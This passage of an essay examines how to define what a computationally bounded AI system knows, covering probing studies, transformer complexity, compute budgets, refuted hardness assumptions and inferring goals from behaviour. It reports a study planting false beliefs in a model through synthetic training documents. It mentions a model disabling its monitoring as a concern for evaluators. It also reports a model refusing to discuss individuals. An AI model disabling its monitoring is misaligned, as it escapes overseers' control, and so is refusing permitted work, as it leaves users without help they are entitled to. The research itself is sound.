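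Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy describe the information in data for an observer with a time limit *T*. Both are defined using programs that assign probabilities to possible data within that limit. The best program minimises the sum of its own length in bits and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and the average encoding length is the time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity measures the patterns the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

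A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. For a polynomial-time observer, its time-bounded entropy is almost the length of the string, and its epiplexity is close to zero because the observer can find no pattern. This result depends on a hardness assumption, since nobody has proved that such generators exist.

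Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells that were either on or off. A fixed rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Given a random starting row, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | What the rows do | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeat in a simple way | Low | Low |
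| 30 | Look random | High | Low |
| 54 | Form patterns that move and collide | Medium | High |

The three programs are about equally short and take the same time to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

Epiplexity differs from usable information in two main ways. *V*-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable, while epiplexity measures the size of the model that the observer needed to predict the rest. *V*-entropy also limits only the computation used for prediction, so the best method in *V* might take enormous amounts of data and computation to find. Finzi and colleagues set one combined limit on training and prediction.

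Higher epiplexity does not always mean better understanding of the data. A model trained on rule 54 with a small budget has to learn many separate facts about the moving patterns. With a large enough budget, a model that writes out the intermediate rows can apply the rule 48 times instead, and the measured epiplexity falls abruptly. We also can't use epiplexity to determine whether a model has learned a particular fact, such as who wrote a certain novel. For that, we can use the model's activations as *X*, the correctness of an answer as *Y*, and a set of probes as *V*.

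### Facts that a probe can find

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use a probe to test whether models know more facts than their outputs show. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one, and define the model's knowledge of that question as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

An external score may use only the probabilities a model gives to possible outputs, while an internal score may use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers better than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

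One of their questions was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Their example had two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When they scored each answer by the probability that the model, Gemma 2 9B, would generate it, the correct answer scored higher in only three pairs, because "Volvo Buses" ranked below all four incorrect answers and "Volvo" ranked below "BMW". When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, the correct answer scored higher in five pairs. With the internal score, it scored higher in all eight.

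The full experiment tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and used another language model to mark them. They added the correct answer by hand if the model had not produced it. They computed the internal score with a linear probe trained on separate questions, so that it could not learn the test facts during training.

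The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

In those cases, the experimenters had supplied the answer, so the probe only had to recognise it. Stalnaker's question whether 43 × 37 = 1591 also supplies the answer. The result shows that the models' activations separate right from wrong answers once somebody proposes them, but it does not show that the models can find the right answer themselves. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they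 added the missing correct answers.

The experiment also doesn't fully test the definition of hidden knowledge, which requires an internal score that beats every possible external score. It compared the probe with only three external scores, and a better way of asking the model might have elicited some of the hidden facts.

### Encoding and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) look for better ways of questioning a model. They distinguish a fact that the model never stored (an empty shelf) from one that it stored but can't retrieve (a lost key), and they test for both without looking inside the model.

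One way to test whether a model encodes a fact is to show it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, then ask it to complete the sentence or to answer a question about what comes next. The model counts as encoding the fact if it is right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks. The test for knowledge uses four questions without the passage. Two are direct, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model counts as knowing the fact if it is right more than half the time on all four.

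One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, with and without a chain of thought before the answer. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without a chain of thought and 11–12% with one.

Recall was worst when a question was unlike the text from which the model had probably learned the fact. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Most models also did worse on the reversed questions, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. They seem to store the association between the band and the club in a form that works in both directions for recognition, but not for recall.

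Thinking helps with these questions even though saying where a band first played does not require several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. In the models optimised for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not directly recall, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This gap suggests that the models were not mainly working the answers out from other facts or making better guesses. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* may also be knowledge that a model can express in the right context.

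For the strongest models, 10–20% of the facts were available only with thinking, which is good evidence that we can't say whether a model knows a fact without specifying a token budget. The tests' pass criteria also affect the results. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four of another set, so some gap between encoding and knowledge would be likely even if recall were only slightly unreliable. The passage before a fact may also help a model guess it, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that were hard to guess.

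### What models say when asked for everything

A tester can also leave the choice of facts to the model. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave 20 models the name of a person, place or other subject and asked for every fact they knew about it. They checked what share of each model's statements were supported by a collection of Wikipedia and web text (precision), and what share of the facts in that collection the model had mentioned (recall).

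No model mentioned more than 35% of the reference facts, far below the 95–98% that Calderon and colleagues report for encoding. Differences in the models and facts probably explain only part of the gap. A person who can answer nearly any question about her home town would also leave out most of what she knows if asked to say all of it.

The models sometimes returned nothing even when they could have answered. Giordano and Razniewski increased the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, and its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. More effort had little effect on the two other models they tested this way. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training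 taught it to avoid talking about individuals.

Giordano and Razniewski define knowledge by a model's behaviour and acknowledge that this is one of several options. Their test is a good guide to what a model will tell a user who makes an open request, but a poor guide to what it could tell someone who asks a specific question. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to know the latter.

### How powerful may a probe be?

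Looking inside the model avoids the problem of reluctance, but the probe used to do so may compute the answer itself. Suppose a model's activations contain both the army's transmitted bit and its key, but the model never combines them. A linear probe will do no better than chance at predicting the message. A slightly larger probe, with one extra layer, can learn to check whether the two bits differ and will be right every time. The larger probe has then decrypted the message, just as the person who reads moves from Searle's waterfall does the chess calculation.

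A claim that a model knows something because a probe can read it needs a limit on the probe. Researchers usually choose linear probes because these can compute little themselves. But this limit can be too strict, since a model might store an answer in a form that its later layers can decode but a linear probe cannot. A more principled limit would be the computing power of the layers after the activations being read, because anything those layers can't decode can't affect the model's answer. The limit should also cover the probe's training, or the probe could memorise the answers from its examples.

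Even a weak probe can detect the wrong property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained to tell whether a model represents a sentence as true. The probes were right over 80% of the time on a set of common facts, which contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had found some property that accompanied truth in the original sentences.

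Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a representation that works like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** What we read from it is mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It fits together logically, and rewording a sentence does not change it.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
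- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing its output.

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. None of the first three is enough alone, because other properties can resemble truth. For example, a representation of "most Westerners believe this" would pass many tests of accuracy and coherence. Accuracy is also hard to test on disputed questions, where we would most like to know what a model thinks.

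If the coherence criterion required a model's beliefs to fit with all their logical consequences, it would require logical omniscience, which limited reasoners lack. Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate consistency, and their examples involve easy steps, such as going from "A and B" to "B and A".

The use criterion separates information that is only present in a model from information that affects what the model does. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) sets a similar requirement, using the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is an internal structure that guides a system's behaviour without being written down as a rule. A system that sorts cats from dogs might seem to follow the rule "pointy ears mean cat" when it is using the pupils instead. We can test which rule fits its behaviour by showing it a dog with floppy ears and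 slitted pupils. To explain why that rule fits, we have to find the internal structure responsible, and changing this structure should change the behaviour. Budding describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's representation of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and its output then placed the Brandenburg Gate on a person's walk to the tower.

By this standard, the evidence in *Inside-Out* is incomplete. The probe shows that the models' activations contain an accurate and readable signal about which answers are right. It doesn't show that the models use this signal, and in the most striking cases a model never produces the right answer. The models ranked answers better when asked whether each one was true than they did by their probability of generating it, which is some indirect evidence of use. A direct test would be to change the signal and check whether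 the models' judgements change.

### The map on the sunken ship

Requiring that a system use its knowledge can also exclude too much. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to define knowledge by its effect on action, measuring how much a system knows about its surroundings by how much a sudden change in them harms its performance. For example, suppose a computer driving a go-kart has been planning for a right turn. If we suddenly swap the right turn for a left turn, the go-kart will take it worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start.

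The definition handles well the case of a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall but records everything on a hard drive. The recordings contain a lot of Shannon information about the track, but the swap doesn't change how the kart drives, so under the definition it knows little about the track.

Flint then gives a counterexample to his own proposal. A ship sails along a coast while an accurate map is being drawn on board, but it sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this definition there was no knowledge on the ship, even though anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map being drawn. Charlie Steiner replied in a comment that we count the map as knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to agents in the world, even before we see anyone use one.

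Usable information makes Steiner's reply more precise. A sailor with a few minutes can predict the next headland from the map, but predicting it from months of raw measurements of wind, depth and bearing would take him far more work. We can therefore say that the ship has the map, even if no one survives to read it, as long as we specify a reader and how much work that reader can do.

The ship example also suggests a weaker version of the use criterion, under which it is enough that the system would use the information in some situation we can describe. The crew would have steered by the map if they had sailed the same coast again. Evaluators have good reason to prefer this version, because if a model has worked out how to disable its monitoring, the developer will want to know before the model does so.

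### Planted facts

One way to test these criteria is to put a false fact into a model and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They used three methods: stating the claim in the model's instructions, editing the parts of the network associated with the claim, and training the model on about 40,000 synthetic documents from a world where the claim is true.

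They measured how deeply the model believed each claim in three ways. Generality is whether the model applies the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny, such as during four rounds of debate with another model that argues against it. For the third, they compared the model's activations for the claim with those for statements it had learned in ordinary training.

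Editing the network failed even the tests of generality. The model given written instructions did well on those tests because it used the claim in its work, but it often gave up the claim under pressure, and its activations for the claim still differed from those for genuine knowledge. An evaluator who tested only its behaviour in ordinary tasks would have concluded that it believed the claim.

Training on documents worked best. The models applied most of the claims widely and defended them in debate, even after being told that their training had included something false. For many claims, the models' activations also resembled those for genuine knowledge. By most of the standards above, these models had false beliefs. Accuracy can therefore only be a starting point for finding beliefs, because a probe selected for accuracy will be of little help where the model believes something false.

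Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. One model learned from its training documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it. Both laws were available to the model, each in a different task, so a report of what it knows about gravity has to specify the task as well as the budget.

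## Which computational limits should count?

An evaluator who states a budget must choose a unit for it, and different units can rank the same two systems differently. For example, a small model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning may cost less to run than a large model that writes fifty. A limit of a hundred tokens would exclude only the small model's answer, while a limit in cents might exclude only the large model's.

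| Limit | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the network | The work between reading a question and producing the next token | People rarely use models this way |
| A chain of thought of fixed length | All the working before the answer | A token takes more work in a large model than in a small one |
| A sum of money | Tokens, attempts, tools and rented computers | Prices change even when the system does not |
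| A list of tools and other agents | Work that the system can delegate | A tool may supply the answer itself |
| Polynomial time | How the work grows over a whole family of questions | It sets no limit on a finite test |

### What a single pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer combines information from different positions in the text. Theorists study transformers by comparing them with circuits, which are made of gates that each take in some bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

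The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The basic argument is to build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and join these circuits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the combined circuit has a fixed depth however long the text is.

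The proofs assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. If the precision is fixed, the network cannot average over a long text and can solve only problems that circuits without majority gates can solve. Such circuits provably cannot determine whether most bits in a long string are 1s.

Multiplication is in TC⁰, so these results do not rule out a single pass confirming that 43 × 37 = 1591, or checking the product of much longer numbers. Nobody knows how to factor numbers with TC⁰ circuits. Deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another through one-way streets also seems to need more depth. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve this problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of layers.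 Adding width instead is much less effective, because a transformer of fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve problems outside TC⁰.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so a claim that no single pass could solve some polynomial-time problem usually depends on a hardness assumption too.

### What a chain of thought adds

How much a chain of thought helps depends on how its length grows with the input length *n*, as Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey shows.

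| Tokens of working | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Only problems solvable in about *n*² steps |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

The results for linear and polynomial amounts of working come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They use a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information across positions.

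A transformer with a polynomial amount of working can solve every problem in P because it can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it writes down what the head does at each step. When it needs the symbol under the head, it adds up the earlier movements to get the head's position, finds the last step when the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

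These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the best possible weights (parameters), which training may not find. They also describe growth rates, while any real model accepts texts only up to some fixed length, such as 256,000 tokens. We can infer little about such a model from growth rates, just as we can infer little from them about chess on an ordinary board. We have to measure a particular network to find out what it can do in one pass.

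### Measurements without visible reasoning

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many consecutive steps models can plan in a single pass. The task resembles a metro map on which several lines of equal length leave one central station. The model sees which stations are neighbours and has to name the first stop on the way from the centre to a given terminus. Every line looks the same near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole route. With five lines, a random guess is right one time in five.

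The models were trained on routes of a single length and rewarded only for the final answer. A model passed at a given length if, for at least one number of lines, it had less than a one in 100,000 chance of reaching its accuracy by luck. A pass therefore shows some ability, though it may be far from reliable.

A small eight-layer transformer passed on routes of three steps but not four, and making it larger did not help. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4, which outsiders could not train, reached seven with a few worked examples and without hidden reasoning. Models trained to write out their working solved twenty-step routes after only twenty training updates.

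The limit seems to come partly from what training can discover. Models trained directly on six-step routes never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step routes could later handle up to eight steps. In earlier research, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long routes managed at least fifteen steps in one pass. So a low score in one pass does not show that a network of that size cannot do better.

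The order in which a network computes intermediate results also matters. To name the capital of a singer's home country, a model first has to identify the country. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes failures in which a model identifies such an intermediate fact too late, with too few layers left to use it. Researchers corrected some of these errors by feeding the late result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the layers that follow.

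A model can also get extra computation from tokens that contain no reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested this by putting filler, such as dots or numbers counting up from 1, between a question and its answer. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question did not help, as we would expect, because each position in these models can use only what comes before it, so computation on that filler could not use the question.

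The experimenters also turned off the written reasoning of a newer model, Kimi K2.5, and showed it examples of answers with filler. It produced filler itself in 71% of attempts. Its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25.

Filler tokens seem to let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more sequential steps. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. For an evaluator, then, "no visible reasoning" is not a fixed computational budget. A model that writes 25 dots before answering has done more computation than one that answers at once, even though a reader learns nothing from the dots. A limit on total tokens covers both cases.

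### Weights as stored advice

Training happens before anyone asks the model a question, and its results stay in the weights. Complexity theorists have a similar notion called advice, which is extra information given to a program. Advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, and they don't count the computation needed to prepare it.

Suppose we want to factor numbers that are the product of two two-digit primes, such as 1591. There are 21 two-digit primes, which give 231 products. We can multiply every pair once, store the results, and then factor any of these numbers by looking it up. Preparing the table takes 231 multiplications and no factoring. Without the table, finding a factor by trying the primes in order takes up to 25 divisions each time. This method is impractical for large primes, because a table for products of two 135-digit primes would need more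 than 10²⁶⁰ entries.

Circuit theorists usually exclude hidden preparation of this kind by requiring that a simple program be able to generate the circuit for every input length, so nobody can build the results of a long computation into it. The results about transformers keep the network's size fixed while the text grows without limit, so anything stored in the weights eventually becomes negligible. But real models have billions of parameters and process texts of at most a few hundred thousand tokens, so stored results can matter a great deal.

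Training computation and answering computation therefore need separate budgets. To say what a system knows now, we should limit only the answering budget, because the system already has its weights, however much computation it took to train them. The training budget matters when we ask what somebody could turn the system into. In the metro task, a change in training raised the number of steps small transformers could do in a single pass from three to at least fifteen. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should expect other people to train it further, and limiting the length of the model's answers doesn't account for what that training could add.

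The distinction is less clear for an agent that keeps notes between tasks, since it can compute a result in one task and look it up in a later one. To account for this, an evaluator can record which notes the agent has at the start of the test and count the computation used to produce any it adds later.

### Money, tools and other agents

Money is the easiest measure to apply when a system uses several kinds of resource. A single price can cover a long chain of thought, a hundred attempts and a rented cluster of processors. Money is also what an attacker or a customer has to spend. But $100 buys more computation every year, so a result stated only in dollars goes out of date. It is better to record the tokens, attempts and processor hours as well.

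If a model uses tools, a definition has to specify whether they count as part of the system. When Weis used Claude to factor a 270-digit number, most of the 30 GPU-years went on running factoring software. Claude alone could not have found the factors in a chain of thought of any practical length, so a definition should credit the combination of model, software and hardware. Likewise, if an agent delegates work to other agents, the definition should credit them together. If a tool is a search engine that already lists the factors, finding them shows only that the agent can search.

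### When hardness assumptions fail

Claims that nobody can compute something in polynomial time, or within some other limit on the number of steps, usually rest on hardness assumptions. Several of these assumptions failed in October 2026.

OpenAI's algorithm, described earlier, refuted the exponential-time hypothesis and its strong version. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) pointed to a simpler refutation by late November. Anthropic also refuted two narrower conjectures, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first was that finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps,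 and the second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places takes essentially *n*³. The new algorithms take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, the first algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring its overheads.

Theorists trusted some of these assumptions more than others. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces the theorist Ryan Williams's personal estimates, from before the refutations, of the probability that each is true: 80% for P ≠ NP, 70% for the exponential-time hypothesis and 25% for the strong version.

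Many results had assumed one of the two hypotheses, and those results have now lost their support:

- **Groups of friends.** The exponential-time hypothesis implied that to find *k* people who all know one another, no method could be much better than trying every group of *k*.
- **Orthogonal vectors.** The strong version implied that to find two rows with no 1 in the same column, in a long table of 0s and 1s, we need roughly *n*² steps for *n* rows.
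- **Edit distance.** The strong version implied that counting the fewest single-character changes between two texts takes roughly *n*² steps.
- **Attention.** Theorists had used the strong version to argue that attention over *n* tokens needs roughly *n*² steps in general, so that no shortcut could make long texts much cheaper without losing accuracy.

All of these conclusions may still be true. Some of the proofs about attention use the orthogonal vectors problem, so they still work if we assume directly that this problem is hard. But an evaluator can no longer cite the strong hypothesis to show that a model of a given size could not have processed a long text within some budget.

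P versus NP remains open. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post on the failed conjectures, had argued for trusting P ≠ NP because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, which he found hard to believe. The only support for the other conjectures was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Gasarch now suggests weaker replacements, which he jokes will hold until AI finds an algorithm that breaks them. One is that no algorithm finds the three numbers in substantially fewer than *n*^1.5 steps.

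Failed attacks by experts are also the main evidence that many encryption and signature schemes are secure. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000.

### Existing, known and available

"There is a fast method" can mean that a fast algorithm exists, that someone knows one, or that a particular system can use one within its computational limits. The 3-SAT results show how much these three claims differ.

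In the mathematical sense, the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis always existed. In August 2026 nobody seems to have known it, and *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, gave the record as about 1.307ⁿ steps. Since October anybody can read the new algorithm, but it doesn't help a system solve a real 3-SAT puzzle. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. For a puzzle with 100 variables, a size people care about, the new algorithm would therefore take about 10³⁰ steps, while the older record-holder takes roughly 4 × 10¹¹, ignoring smaller factors.

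A method can be within a system's reach even if no expert knows it. On 15 October, no published method solved 3-SAT in less than exponential time, yet a model that already existed needed only 14 million tokens to find one. A method is available to a system if the system can recall it or work it out, and then run it, without the total computation exceeding the limit.

A system's knowledge should be defined by what it could have computed with the resources available to it. The mere existence of a program that outputs the right answer is too weak a test, because a trivial program can print the answer to any single question. What experts know is relevant only as evidence of what a system could have computed, and it is becoming weaker evidence about strong models. Assumptions about computational hardness are also best treated as evidence. If one fails, the evaluator has to revise the estimate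 of what the system could have computed, but not the definition of knowledge.

### Is every budget arbitrary?

A limit of 2,000 tokens or $100 is arbitrary. Under a 2,000-token limit, a system that needs 2,001 tokens to reach an answer counts as not knowing it, which seems absurd. A more serious worry is that an evaluator who wants a reassuring result can get one by choosing a small budget.

One reply is to report results at many budgets without setting a cut-off. For example, an agent might factor the 231 products of two-digit primes by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on as divisors, in order.

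| Divisions allowed | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products it can factor | 0% | 9% | 34% | 61% | 81% | 100% |

The table describes the agent's ability without specifying how many divisions are enough for "knowing", just as we can measure people's heights without deciding who is tall. It also shows what a second agent gains from a stored table of products, since that agent would score 100% with no divisions.

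A curve still involves choices, because tokens, attempts and tools can vary separately, and a single curve has to hold some of them fixed or convert them into money. Its shape also depends on the task. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task because longer working was known to help with mathematics, but its effect on other tasks was less clear. Every curve also ends at the largest budget tested. It may be flat up to that point and rise soon afterwards, so extending it by eye is risky. For example, a test of Anthropic's model on 3-SAT that stopped at one million tokens might have found nothing.

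People deciding whether to release a model also need a yes-or-no answer, which requires a cut-off. They can set it by asking how much the people they are worried about could afford to spend. If a criminal group would pay $100,000 to forge signatures, a test limited to $1,000 of spending is too small, whatever "know" means. Behavioural definitions require a similar choice about which situations count, and an ideal definition avoids such a choice only by assuming logical omniscience.

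## How can a limited agent's goals be told apart from its inability?

An agent's computational limits also affect what we can conclude from its failures. A chess program that loses may have been trying to win with too little time to search, or it may not have been trying to win. To tell which, we need to know how well a program that was trying to win could have played on the same machine.

### The best program for a machine

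*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four standards of rationality. One is perfect rationality, which requires an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is), given what it has observed. No real program meets this standard outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time and the world changes in the meantime.

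A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time before it chooses a move.

An agent with metalevel rationality also chooses the best computations for each decision. In chess, it would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move within the time limit. But working out which positions to examine takes computation too, and is often harder than choosing the move.

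The fourth standard, bounded optimality, applies to the whole program instead of to single actions or computations. Suppose a machine *M* can run any program in a set *L*_M, and will face an environment drawn from a set **E** with known probabilities. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs the program *l*. The definition is:

- A program *l* is bounded-optimal if no other program in *L*_M has a higher value of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

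Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because the environment carries on while the program runs. A machine with finite memory can always meet the standard. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a mail-sorting machine that must read each letter's address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, whose times and qualities come from one of their worked examples. Quality is the expected reward for acting on the procedure's answer.

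| Procedure | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The best program runs C if letters arrive every eight seconds and B if they arrive every six. If the next letter is instead equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds, C has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.21. Running A and then B is worth 0.25, because the machine has A's answer ready if the letter arrives between two and seven seconds (50% × 0.2) and B's answer after that (30% × 0.5). Running B alone is also worth 0.25.

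A mail sorter that never uses its most accurate procedure may still be doing as well as its machine allows. An observer who compared it with a perfect reasoner would wrongly conclude that it had only a weak goal of sending letters to the right place.

Bounded optimality defines how well a machine could serve a given goal, and we can compare that with what the agent does. It doesn't identify the agent's own goals, because the utility function is part of the problem the designer is solving, and the program need not represent it anywhere. In practice, we can rarely find the best program for a machine as complicated as a language model, so we need a substitute for that program.

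There are several related theories. The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that satisfice, meaning that they deliberate only until they find an option that meets a preset standard. The bounded rational inductive agents described earlier have to learn from rewards over many decisions. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, charge the agent for deliberating. Their agent starts with a probability *Q*(*x*) of choosing each option *x*, and deliberation changes this to *P*(*x*). It maximises its expected utility minus a cost for the change:

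- Σ *P*(*x*) *U*(*x*) − (1/α) Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The agent chooses each option *x* with a probability proportional to *Q*(*x*) × e^(α*U*(*x*)), where *Q*(*x*) is its initial probability of choosing *x*, *U*(*x*) is what *x* is worth, and α measures how rational the agent is. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and the agent starts with no preference, it picks the better one 73% of the time when α = 1 and 95% of the time when α = 3.

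But the solution depends only on α multiplied by *U*(*x*). An agent with α = 1 that values the better option at 3 will also pick it 95% of the time. We can't tell from its choices alone whether it has a strong preference and deliberates badly or a weak preference and deliberates well.

### One behaviour, many goals

The ambiguity can also affect what kind of goal we attribute to an agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium for selfish players with unlimited computing power is to defect. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that selfish players can reach an essentially cooperative equilibrium if their memories are small enough relative to the number of rounds. Two programs that cooperate may therefore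 care about each other, or they may be selfish and have little memory.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that walks to a blue star when there is no other star. When there is also an orange star, it walks to that one instead. But when the route to the orange star is harder to find, even though it is not longer, the agent walks to the blue star again. No perfect planner with fixed values for the two stars would do this. The natural explanation is that the agent prefers the orange star but can look only a few steps ahead.

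Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that many other explanations fit equally well. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). An observer sees only the policy and must infer both the reward function and the planner. The table gives five explanations of the agent in the maze.

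| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Stars, preferably orange | It looks a few steps ahead and heads for the best result it can see |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule, whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes the most rewarding next move |
| To avoid exactly the moves it makes | It takes the least rewarding next move |
| To avoid stars, especially orange ones | It does what the planner in the first row would do with the opposite goal |

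Any goal fits any behaviour, because we can always pair the goal with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

An assistant that tries to serve the agent's goals could therefore make serious mistakes. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the agent's true goal. Whatever the assistant does, its regret would be at least half the largest regret possible under some goal that the observed behaviour can't rule out.

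### Why simplicity does not settle it

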